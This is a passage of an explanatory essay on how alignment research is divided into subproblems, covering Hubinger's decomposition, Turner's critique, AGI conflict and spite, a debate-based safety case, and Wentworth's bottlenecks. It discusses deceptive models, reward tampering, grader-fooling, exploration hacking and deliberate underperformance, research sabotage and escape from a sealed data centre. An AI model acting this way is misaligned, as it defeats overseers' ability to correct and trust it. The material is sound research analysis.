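3. Intent alignment ∧ capability robustness → impact alignment. The model has an acceptable goal and pursues it competently, so its actions are acceptable.

Hubinger says that solving a problem's parts solves the problem, but that the reverse need not hold. The clearest example is inner alignment, which concerns a "mesa-optimizer", a learned optimizer inside the model that searches for actions that serve some goal. A model might instead act on a large collection of learned rules of thumb, without such a search. It would have no mesa-optimizer to align, but it could still be objective robust, and so intent aligned. Inner alignment is one way to get objective robustness, and researchers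 need it only for models that contain a mesa-optimizer.

Deception shows why this matters for choosing research. A model might behave well in training only because it plans to pursue some other goal later. Hubinger classifies such deception as a failure of inner alignment if it requires an inner optimizer, and otherwise as a failure of objective robustness. A method that finds and corrects inner optimizers would therefore be enough to prevent deception only if deception requires one.

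The definitions have also needed some revision. One commenter pointed out that a model could score perfectly on any finite set of training data by memorizing the answers, and then do anything once in use, so no objective would count as outer aligned. Hubinger answered that a perfect score must cover every input the model ever receives, including those after its release.

The second arrow still has a gap if we read the definitions strictly. Outer alignment concerns only models that score perfectly, but objective robustness requires only that a model do nothing seriously bad by the standard of the base objective. Suppose the reward for repairing software falls very slightly when a model leaks customers' data. A model with a perfect score never leaks anything, so the objective can be outer aligned. But a model whose goal leads to one large leak loses almost no reward, so it can count as objective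 robust and still do something its overseers consider a disaster. Closing the gap requires an objective for which even a nearly perfect score guarantees acceptable behavior, and such an objective is harder to find.

### A catastrophic mistake with good intentions

A reviewer of Hubinger's post raises a problem for the third arrow. In the reviewer's example, an AI researcher with good intentions unwittingly builds a powerful misaligned AI, and the result is a catastrophe. If the arrow holds, the researcher must lack capability robustness, but the reviewer can't see in what sense that is true.

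Hubinger's explanation of the arrow suggests an answer. Capability robustness is meant to ensure that a model with acceptable goals *always* takes acceptable actions. Someone who wants a good future and accidentally destroys it has pursued that goal very badly, so they aren't capability robust.

This answer preserves the implication by making capability robustness a much stronger requirement. Consider a system that faces 10,000 decisions, each of which could end in catastrophe, and gets each one right with probability 0.9999. It performs extremely well by ordinary standards, but if its errors are independent, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one. If this system counts as performing well, good intentions and robust capabilities do not imply safety. They do imply it if "performs well" means "never makes a catastrophic mistake", but capability robustness then includes much of the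 safety problem.

The reviewer adds that no-free-lunch theorems imply that no agent can perform well in every possible situation. Anyone who claims that a system is capability robust must therefore specify in which situations, and the claim that the parts are sufficient holds only for those situations.

### Turner's objection: the parts are harder than the whole

A division can be logically valid and still be a poor research plan. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner (2022) criticizes a plan in which developers write an objective that captures what they want, train an AI system on it, and get the system to care only about that objective. Turner thinks that neither half of this plan is necessary and that each may be harder than the whole alignment problem.

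Developers who want an AI system to make diamonds might build a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and train the system to seek high grades. If they succeed completely, the system cares about grades and not about diamonds. A very capable system would look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner is 95% confident that any such grader can be fooled. Researchers have not managed to write a safe objective even for copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. Turner takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from needing a grader that nothing can fool, rather than from the complexity of human values.

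Turner also argues that outer alignment is impossible if it means building a physical device that gives high scores only when good things happen. An AI system that seeks high scores and can affect the device will eventually do better by tampering with it. Suppose honest work earns 1 point a day, while tampering costs a penalty of 100 points and then earns 10 points a day. Tampering is ahead after 12 days. Designers can raise the penalty, but if the system cares about a long enough future, the later gains outweigh the penalty. The argument is weaker for systems that care only about the near future or cannot reach the device.

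Turner instead treats reward as a chisel. A trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it treats for just lifting its front paws. The trainer ultimately wants more than that, but these early treats help produce the right behavior. Similarly, the rewards used to train an AI system need not describe the final goal, as long as they shape a system with acceptable values.

Human beings are Turner's main evidence that this can work. The brain has reward circuits, but people don't simply pursue whatever activates them. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends is not maximizing reward, so in Hubinger's terms human values are a failure of inner alignment. Activating these circuits is also not a safe objective to maximize. Turner cites a woman with a brain electrode for chronic pain who stimulated herself so compulsively that she neglected her family and hygiene. If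 humans are the only known source of human values, then the only process known to have produced those values had neither a safe objective nor inner alignment, the two halves of the plan.

An AI system may not need perfect values either. Turner expects AI systems to learn many values, as people do. If a system cares about both protecting people and making paperclips, it might do both. Its concern for people would still have to be strong enough to survive as the system reflects on its values.

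None of this refutes the claim that outer and inner alignment, together with capability robustness, would be sufficient. Turner argues that they are not necessary and that researchers are unlikely to achieve them. The second point applies in a weak form to every division of this kind, because the chance of solving all the parts cannot exceed the chance of solving the whole.

Dividing a problem into parts can still make it easier to work on, just as a stronger theorem is sometimes easier to prove. But the more the parts require beyond what the whole problem requires, the more possible solutions the plan excludes.

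Several replies narrow the dispute by weakening what each part must achieve. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes that outer alignment need only hold for a particular AI system with its actual abilities. A grader that a superintelligence could fool may be adequate for a weaker system that can't fool it. The researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about a draft of Turner's essay, arguing that the reward only has to track what people want closely enough that the system can't predict where the two differ. These weaker requirements are easier to meet but guarantee less, since developers would have to establish outer alignment again for a more capable system.

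Hubinger privately gave Turner a looser definition, in which the aim is a model that has the goal the reward function describes. Turner illustrates it with a person who watches an AI system through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching gold coins. The system could fool the person with a fake display, but if training had made it care about gold coins, it would have no reason to. Turner disagrees much less with this version. Hubinger also concedes that the original terms assumed aligned systems would be built by finding a good objective and then training a model to optimize it, and calls that assumption "our biggest mistake" in formulating them.

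A reviewer of Turner's essay accepts that rewards only shape a system, but concludes that this makes alignment harder, because developers have even less control over the result if the reward doesn't determine what the system will care about. Turner agrees that predicting how training shapes a system's values is the central unsolved problem, and the essay doesn't offer a method for predicting it.

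The human evidence is also modest. Turner estimates it at about one bit, which doubles the odds in favor of Turner's view and would move someone from 50% to 67%. Evolution and upbringing show that a bypass exists for human brains, but not that developers can find a similar one for AI in time. Turner's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that outer and inner alignment are strictly necessary, but it doesn't help a funder estimate how much solving either would add to AI safety.

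There are other ways to bypass inner alignment. The same commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* distinguishes the threat that AI systems pursue bad goals from the project of giving them good ones. "AI control" researchers address the threat without solving inner alignment, by trying to keep systems from causing harm even if their goals are bad.

### Why intent alignment may not be enough

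Solving intent alignment would achieve much more than solving most subproblems, but it may still be insufficient for a good outcome. One reason is that the overseers may have bad intentions. A small group could use obedient AI systems to seize power, and more obedient systems would make this easier.

The overseers may also disagree with one another. The online essay *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AI systems that faithfully serve people with conflicting aims will have conflicting aims too, and could act on them much faster than courts, elections or negotiations can settle the disputes. It concludes that only democratic procedures can resolve these conflicts, because the people affected have to accept the result.

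This argument holds only if AI systems act before anyone can intervene and can't negotiate settlements that their users would accept. Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't make intent alignment less necessary. A commenter on the essay agrees that aligning AI with society's values is important, but would not dismiss intent alignment, since many people working on AI safety think catastrophe could happen in many ways.

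One possible remedy is to give AI systems some values beyond obedience. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* defends building in "prosocial drives", which would lead an AI system to benefit society without being told to. It also discusses the worry that such drives make a takeover more likely, because a system that cares about human flourishing in general might seek power to promote it. It recommends that companies reassure users and regulators by publishing what drives their systems have and making these claims as easy to check as possible.

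Any argument from parts assumes that the solutions to the parts are compatible. The argument shows that alignment follows if all the parts hold at once, but researchers usually work on them separately. If a solution to one part undermines the solution to another, solving each part separately is not enough.

### How intent-aligned systems could end up in conflict

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni apply Hubinger's division to a specific catastrophe, a destructive conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broad abilities comparable to or beyond those of humans. They ask whether technical work to prevent such conflicts would add anything to work on alignment.

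The work can matter only if AGI systems would otherwise fight. Capable systems have a strong reason not to, since war destroys resources they could have divided. But each side may be unable to prove its strength or commit credibly to a settlement. Better ways to disclose information and make commitments would remove some of these causes of conflict. They would not by themselves prevent conflicts that arise from poor coordination or from systems that want to harm each other.

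Clifton and colleagues then focus on "unendorsed" conflict, conflict that the human overseers would, on reflection, have rejected when they deployed their systems. They exclude wars that people order their AI systems to fight, because technical work on the systems is not meant to change human motives.

Their analysis of how intent-aligned systems could still end up in such a conflict takes the form of a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show which combinations of failures cause an accident. In symbols,

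U = (K ∨ M) ∧ F.

U is unendorsed conflict. K means that a system lacks an ability it needs to cooperate. M means that it misunderstands the overseer preferences that matter for cooperation. F means that consulting the overseers fails to prevent the conflict. So unendorsed conflict occurs only if a system makes a mistake and the mistake isn't corrected.

An AI system can misunderstand the stakes, such as how bad its overseers would consider a particular war, or how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. For instance, people often wrongly assume that one side can gain in a negotiation only if the other loses. A system that learned its overseers' preferences from their behavior might mistake this error for a preference.

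Consultation should catch many such mistakes, because an intent-aligned system has every reason to check before doing something irreversible. Clifton and colleagues describe three ways in which this safeguard could fail:

- Developers may lock in a design that can't solve the problems of disclosure and commitment. Early in a race between several AI projects, adopting technology that makes cooperation easier may seem too risky.
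- AI systems may unintentionally corrupt their overseers' preferences. The overseers might then approve a conflict that they would have rejected when they deployed the system.
- A catastrophe may leave the overseers unable to intervene, so that the system acts on its misunderstanding.

Two AI systems bargaining over territory can each gain by being the first to commit to demanding 70% of it, because the other then does better to accept 30% than to fight. If both commit before learning what the other has done, the result is war. This can happen even if each system was trying to serve its overseers throughout, and consulting the overseers afterwards doesn't help if neither system can withdraw its commitment.

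Such a conflict looks less likely in the fault tree than it would if one failure were enough to cause it, because the probabilities of the two failures multiply. If an intent-aligned system makes a dangerous mistake in 10% of cases, and consultation fails to correct 20% of those mistakes, the chance of conflict is 2%. But the 20% has to be measured in cases where the system makes a mistake. A rushed negotiation makes mistakes more likely and leaves less time to consult, so a failure rate measured under calm conditions would be too low.

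These scenarios fit Hubinger's diagram, in which impact alignment requires both intent alignment and capability robustness. They are failures of capability robustness, and the practical question is whether intent-aligned systems would acquire the missing capabilities anyway. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that people are likely to disagree about how probable and serious the scenarios are, rather than whether they are possible. The examples show that intent alignment isn't strictly sufficient, but they are hypothetical, so they don't show how often it would fail.

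### Reducing spite in misaligned systems

In *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), the last post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's series, Clifton and colleagues also argue that developers might be able to influence how a system behaves in a conflict even if intent alignment fails. Giving the system a detailed bargaining strategy would be difficult, but developers might be able to make a coarse change to its preferences.

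Their main example is spite. The center's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines it as a preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating others' preferences for its own sake. Training could produce spite by rewarding systems for doing better than one another. Suppose two AI systems would each score 10 points, but one can take an action that lowers its own score to 9 and its rival's to 7. Rewarding each system for its own score would discourage that action, but keeping whichever system scores higher would select the system that took it.

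We can write such a system's apparent objective as

r1 − c × r2,

where r1 is its own reward, r2 is its rival's, and c is a positive number that measures its spite. A misaligned system may not care about reward itself, but about some proxy for it, f1, and it may harm its rival by reducing a similar proxy, f2. Developers may have no idea what these proxies are. But they can still predict that competitive training favors an objective of the form f1 − c × f2, and they can avoid training systems that way.

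Clifton and colleagues illustrate this with SmartVault, an imaginary AI security system from research on eliciting latent knowledge. Developers train two SmartVault systems together and keep the one that earns more human approval. This gives each system an incentive to make the other earn less approval. The developers may not know how to make either system report honestly, but they can remove the incentive for spite by not rewarding either system for outperforming the other.

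Human evolution is a rough parallel. From the way early humans competed and cooperated, an observer might have predicted that humans would sometimes want to help or harm others, but could hardly have predicted exactly what they would come to value.

Clifton and colleagues assume that a misaligned system eventually starts "playing the training game", behaving well to earn reward whatever its real goals are. After that point, training may change its behavior without changing its goals. For the argument to work, less competitive training therefore has to shape the system's goals before then, and the effects have to last. The center wrote in a later report that evidence on whether early goals influence a system's eventual goals would change its view of how valuable this work is.

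Spite toward one training partner would become a wider danger only if it also generalized. Clifton and colleagues think generalization is more likely if a system trains in several competitive environments, because "work out what my opponent wants and prevent it" is simpler than a separate spiteful rule for each environment.

Reducing spite could also backfire, because other AI systems might offer worse deals to an aligned system that they consider less vengeful. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* expects this effect to be small, partly because those other systems may know little about what shaped the aligned system's preferences. But it rates the work as only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

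### When one solution makes another redundant

Work on conflict would be redundant if intent alignment were both sufficient and necessary for reducing the risk of unendorsed conflict. The work would have nothing left to prevent if intent alignment were achieved, and it would not help otherwise. Clifton and colleagues argue that intent alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary, though either claim would be enough to show that the work isn't redundant.

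We can express this as a gain. Let q be the probability of intent alignment, g1 the gain from work on conflict in worlds with it, and g0 the gain in worlds without it. If the work doesn't affect q, then

Δ = q × g1 + (1 − q) × g0.

If intent alignment is sufficient to prevent the conflict, g1 = 0. Work on conflict is then redundant if it also makes no difference in misaligned worlds, so that g0 = 0. This second condition is what "necessary" means here. It doesn't require intent alignment to be part of every peaceful outcome, since misaligned systems might happen never to fight.

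Clifton and colleagues recommend two kinds of research. Work on helping intent-aligned systems avoid disastrous bargaining decisions contributes to g1, so it becomes more valuable as intent alignment becomes more likely. Work on preventing spite contributes mainly to g0, so it becomes less valuable. Suppose a bargaining project has g1 = 0.02, a spite project has g0 = 0.03, and neither has other effects. The two are then equally valuable when q is 60%, and a funder should prefer the bargaining project if they think q is higher than that and the spite project if they think it is lower.

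The value of g0 also depends on the target outcome. If misaligned AI systems have already taken over, making them less spiteful doesn't give control back to humans, so g0 may be close to zero for the target "no loss of human control". Clifton and colleagues care about these worlds because a war between misaligned systems could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. They note that the case for their work is stronger for people who prioritize preventing extreme suffering.

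Inner alignment can be redundant in the same way. If developers could ensure objective robustness by another method, perhaps by proving that a model performs well on its base objective in every relevant situation, solving inner alignment would add nothing to Hubinger's argument. A solution to inner alignment is therefore worth less to a funder when the other method is more likely to succeed.

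## How does a safety case show what a set of solutions would suffice for?

Hubinger's diagram concerns AI systems in general, whereas a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe for a given use in a given setting. It breaks the claim that the system is safe into smaller claims that together imply it, and breaks those down further until evidence can support each one directly. In a safety case *sketch*, some of that evidence does not exist yet. Each gap is an open problem, and if the argument is valid, filling all the gaps would be sufficient to show that the system is safe for that use and setting.

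UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adopted this method in its alignment research agenda of May 2025. It expects many gaps to turn out to be well-defined problems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, which specialists can work on in parallel. (The Alignment Project, a fund that the institute supports, awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round.)

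The same month, four of the institute's researchers worked through an example in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). They do not think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind, and they wrote the sketch to find out what is missing.

### An AI researcher in a sealed data centre

The sketch is about a slightly superhuman AI system that a company uses for its own AI research. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy works as an agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a research question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, which replaces one or two weeks of human labour, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

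Developers can't easily check such papers themselves, so Buhl and colleagues propose training the system through debate. Two AI debaters argue about whether an answer is correct, a judge decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement until it is simple enough to judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One debater says that a function returns a wrong value, the other denies it, and they end up disagreeing only about which version of a software library is installed, which a person can check without understanding the program.

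The safety argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, in which neither debater could earn much more by playing differently.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system answers at most a small share of questions wrongly.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that error rate.

If any of these is missing, the argument fails, although the system might still be safe for some other reason. If a reviewer gives each claim a 90% probability assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

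The sketch covers research sabotage in detail. Even if that argument were complete, a full safety case would also need arguments about malicious code, the agent's escape from the data centre, and the copy that answers questions.

### Has training really reached an equilibrium?

Reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded behaviour, but only if the system tries it. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) defines exploration hacking as strategically changing what one tries during training to influence the outcome. For example, a debater might know a counterargument that exposes a common kind of false result but never use it. Training could then level off while false results of that kind still win, and developers could mistake the plateau for an equilibrium.

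The sketch therefore requires "exploration guarantees", evidence that the system is not passing up large rewards. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust ones and call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the opponent finds no way to reduce the frozen debater's reward, that debater was probably already playing well. But both debaters are versions of the same system, so the opponent might be passing up rewards too.

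Exploration hacking was a hypothesis when the sketch appeared. Jang and colleagues have since trained models to underperform on purpose at certain tasks. These models resisted further training meant to bring out the hidden abilities, while still performing well on related tasks. Fairly simple monitoring could detect them, and training on worked examples quickly restored the abilities. The researchers also found that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about limiting their exploration if they know enough about their training.

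This shows that exploration hacking is possible, but not that it arises by itself, since the researchers taught the models to do it. The success of the monitoring is only mildly reassuring, because a system that developed the strategy itself might hide it better. The experiments also tested attempts to bring out abilities, whereas debate training is meant to instil honesty.

Training may also fail to reach a good equilibrium even if the models don't deliberately resist it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that do not know in advance how the judge decides and have to learn from the verdicts. They prove that in some cases opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, but it undermines the assumption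 that debaters will learn to give true answers if the game rewards them.

Resolution, a nonprofit that two of the sketch's authors helped found in 2026, calls debate "useless" if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria. It hopes to prove that training methods are safe under certain assumptions about how training works, but does not aim to prove that neural networks satisfy those assumptions. Even if it succeeds, developers will need other evidence that the assumptions are close enough to the truth.

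### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate doesn't help, even when played perfectly, if a dishonest debater can win. The best-known way this can happen is through an "obfuscated argument", which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. The dishonest debater divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater has to point to the false one, it will probably fail, and training will reward the dishonest debater.

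In prover-estimator debate, the method Buhl and colleagues had in mind, the prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gets a larger reward the further off that probability is.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can reject the main claim and give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to 1 point, so she gains very little by hiding it.

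However, Bob can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its steps. The method therefore needs to assume that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

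For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is about 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most about a 4% chance of being wrong. In a proof with 99 steps, one wrong step is enough to ruin the conclusion, so ρ is 99, and a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 99% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

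Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, if the system can find stable arguments and answer the questions they raise, it answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in equilibrium. The conditions are demanding because each must hold with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. If ρ is 4 and debates have five levels, guaranteeing fewer than 1 error in 1,000 answers requires each condition to fail on no more than about 1 question in 20 million. Training might work under weaker conditions, but this theorem does not show that it would.

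The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists and needs moderately more computation than the prover. The procedure used to construct this estimator requires access to the correct answers, so developers would need another way to find it. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

A failure of stability is less dangerous than a failure that lets dishonest arguments win, because prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes the system less useful but no less safe. However, a developer who finds the system useless may turn to one trained by a less careful method.

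*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler method for the same class of problems. Alice again divides a claim into subclaims. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random to debate further. In the drug example, if the main claim is false, at least a quarter of the studies Alice calls supportive are not, so a random choice has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of those. Over five levels, the chance of catching Alice is at least 1 in 1,024. Catching a lie reliably would therefore take thousands of debates, whereas checking every final subclaim would take about 9.5 billion judgments if each claim had 99 subclaims.

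This method's guarantee covers each individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee covered questions only on average. The method also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can do substantially better if it can only ask for human judgments, without using knowledge of how people reach them. Within that framework, stability is close to a necessary condition for efficient debate. A method outside the framework might not need stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, for example, that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with computer-checkable proofs and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

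### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Every debate ends with a judgment, so the judge has to be right often enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones do not. For example, if a judge tends to believe any claim that comes with impressive statistics, training rewards debaters for citing them, and the equilibrium favours persuasion over truth.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest requirements. In their sketch, AI models simulate the human judges, so developers would have to show both that people judge well and that the models judge as people would.

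Lechner and colleagues prove that debate can be much more sensitive to wrong verdicts than ordinary learning is to wrong labels. When a system learns from ordinary labelled examples, its error rate can fall towards the share of labels that are wrong. In some cases of debate where the best learner would make d mistakes with perfect feedback, k wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × k.

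Experiments with AI judges have given mixed results. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get wrong answers approved, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a second debater criticized each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

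The improvement depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards longer ones. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

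These debates had only one or two replies, so they did not test the repeated division into subclaims that makes obfuscated arguments possible. The results also may not carry over to human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a difference between human and AI judges that is encouraging for debates judged by humans but worrying for a plan that relies on AI models to simulate human judges.

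*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also offers some evidence that models are most persuasive when they defend what they believe. But arguing against their beliefs could lead them to produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments, so a judge who rewards quality may still reward the wrong side.

### Does the error rate hold, and who chooses the errors?

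A system that is honest in training may behave differently in use, either because it meets unfamiliar situations or because it was only pretending to be honest. In the sketch's solution, developers use debate to evaluate every answer and action, and regularly retrain the system on the results. The system then has the same incentive to be honest in use as it had in training.

Retraining corrects mistakes only after they happen, so this works only if the first few mistakes are tolerable. Paul Christiano calls such a setting "low-stakes". If D is the most damage that one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions before the next retraining, then D × k must be small compared with everything at stake. Suppose an AI system suggests changes to a program, each of which costs at most £100 to undo, and developers retrain the system every 1,000 suggestions. It can do at most £100,000 of damage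 before they correct it. If a single action could release a dangerous system, retraining would come too late however often developers did it.

Even in a low-stakes setting, the harm that errors do depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. A system with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 makes about 10 errors in 10,000 answers. Suppose a false research result would survive checking only if three particular answers were all wrong. If errors fall at random, the chance of this is 0.001³, or one in a billion, but a system that can choose where its errors fall could cause it with three of its ten. UK AISI points out in its agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as random, whereas in the worst case for safety the system controls them.

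Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error does as much harm as possible, and argue that sabotage would take more errors than the agent can make in one run. If a run consists of 1,000 actions, the same error rate allows an average of one error per run. That average doesn't rule out sabotage that takes five errors, because nine perfect runs and one with ten errors also average one error per run. Resetting the data centre between runs is meant to prevent the agent from planning to concentrate its errors in one run. However, Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or might coordinate across runs without communicating because the underlying system is the same.

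The final paper also has to pass several debates, and developers discard it if it fails even one. If each debate had an independent 50% chance of catching a false paper, only about 3% of false papers would pass all five debates. But a false paper will pass all five if it relies on a mistake the judge always makes, so this last safeguard also depends on good human input.

Continued training may make the system more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to commit sabotage than developers assumed. Such training can therefore support the claim about the error rate while weakening the claim that the setting tolerates that rate.

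In a high-stakes setting, where a few actions could cause a catastrophe, both of these claims fail. Buhl and colleagues say that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They hope that early systems, used carefully, could do research that makes later ones safe. They also suggest holding debates about possible actions before the system takes any, which would reduce the number of bad actions but not guarantee that none gets through. Solving every problem in the sketch would therefore suffice for one system in a cautious setting, but not for superintelligence in general.

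### Is honesty necessary for a safe superintelligence?

UK AISI chose honesty as its first target partly because honesty, at least in some domains, is "likely to be a necessary condition for the safety of superintelligent systems". It argues that a dishonest system could hide facts that matter for safety.

This is a good reason not to trust a dishonest system, but it doesn't show that every such system is unsafe. Developers might confine a dishonest superintelligence and accept only mathematical proofs that a simple program can check, so they wouldn't have to believe anything it said. This is a real counterexample to the institute's claim if confinement works, but a superintelligence might use deception to escape. A system might also lie about trivial matters but never about anything dangerous, which is compatible with the claim because it covers only some domains. The claim is most plausible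 for systems that people can't oversee without relying on the systems' own reports. It also sets aside the option of bypassing the problem by not building superintelligence.

The debate sketch defines "honesty" as giving correct answers, which is stricter than the everyday meaning, since an honest system can be mistaken. Safety doesn't require correct answers to every question. Correct answers about dangers would give overseers what they need from honesty, but may be harder to achieve. UK AISI lists a formal definition of honesty as an open problem, partly because debate might work with weaker stability assumptions if the aim were honesty instead of correctness.

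The institute also says that many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. Honesty is therefore useful against those routes, but it isn't sufficient for safety, because a perfectly honest system could still help a malicious user.

### Is honesty enough to trust automated alignment research?

Using AI systems to do alignment research is one of the sketch's main purposes. UK AISI says that honesty may be necessary for trusting such research but is not sufficient, because an AI doing the research could be "honest but wrong".

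*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the sketch, develops this worry. It assumes that the AIs doing the research are not secretly pursuing goals of their own, and argues that their work could still convince developers that a dangerous system is safe. Much of this work consists of judgments that people cannot reliably check, such as what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger one. If training rewards research that looks right to people, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss.

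Combining correct studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose three studies each suggest that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 1 in 1,000, but if they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, it can be as high as 1 in 10. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share assumptions if they share training data and methods, so a developer who treats their studies as independent may be far too confident. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, developers might discover one by releasing a dangerous system.

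The argument doesn't show how often this would happen, but it refutes sufficiency, since honesty doesn't rule out shared mistakes. It also gives developers a reason to want more than honesty from debate, because sincerely reporting a mistaken judgment doesn't correct it.

The claim that honesty is necessary has clearer exceptions. People can trust a dishonest researcher's proof if a computer checks it, or an experiment if they can repeat it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports progress on ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. For such problems, independent tests can remove much of the need to trust the researcher. But the paper warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where developers would have to rely much more on the AI researcher's honesty.

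## How is it argued that every safe path needs a subproblem solved?

UK AISI's claim about honesty has exceptions because a claim of necessity covers every path to safety, including paths nobody has thought of. A single path that avoids the subproblem refutes it. Nobody can check every path, so researchers who think a subproblem is necessary have to argue indirectly. They may survey many plans and find that most get stuck on the same problem. They may argue that methods which seem to avoid the problem depend on a solution to it. Or they may imagine a much easier version of the task and ask which problems would remain.

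### Problems on which many plans get stuck

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier, a device that strengthens electrical signals without vacuum tubes. Nobody then knew the steps to building one, whereas a student who wants to become a doctor can follow a known path. The first concrete plans failed because they rested on wrong assumptions, and it wasn't obvious which ones were wrong.

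Wentworth advises working on "robust bottlenecks", subproblems that many different plans get stuck on. For an inventor trying to build an amplifier, that would have meant finding ways to build prototypes quickly from unusual materials, make electric fields and charges visible, and work out which variables to control to repeat an odd result. This might have shown that very pure silicon was important, whichever plan the inventor started with.

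The argument is inductive. A problem that blocks plans under many different assumptions is more likely to block plans under assumptions that nobody has considered yet. But the induction is only as reliable as the sample of plans, and ten plans by the same researcher may all share an assumption that the researcher hasn't noticed. The conclusion also depends on what the plans are meant to achieve. An engineer in 1940 who only wanted to amplify signals could have avoided all of these problems by using a vacuum tube.

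Wentworth's main candidate for alignment is understanding "natural abstraction", which means explaining which features of the world many different minds, human or artificial, will come to use as concepts, and how to find those concepts inside a mind. In a gas, for example, molecules collide chaotically, so any uncertainty about their motion grows until almost all the detail no longer helps with prediction. Only a few quantities, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, remain useful for predicting the gas. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all have to summarize the gas in the same way, because the chaos is a property of the gas rather than of the observer.

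Wentworth's yearly post on research strategy, *The Plan* (2023), describes how very different approaches to alignment get stuck on this problem. One approach is to read an AI system's internal concepts, find a good goal among them, and redirect the system toward it. Researchers who try to read these concepts usually start by assuming a unit of meaning, such as a single neuron, and then find that it stands for several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks they need a theory of which units are natural and a precise way to express the human concepts those units are supposed to match.

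Another approach is to develop a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. An early step might be a procedure that finds anything in a physics simulation that copies itself, as a bacterium does. Wentworth guesses that about 80% of this problem is defining what makes one thing a copy of another, given that the two are never identical atom for atom.

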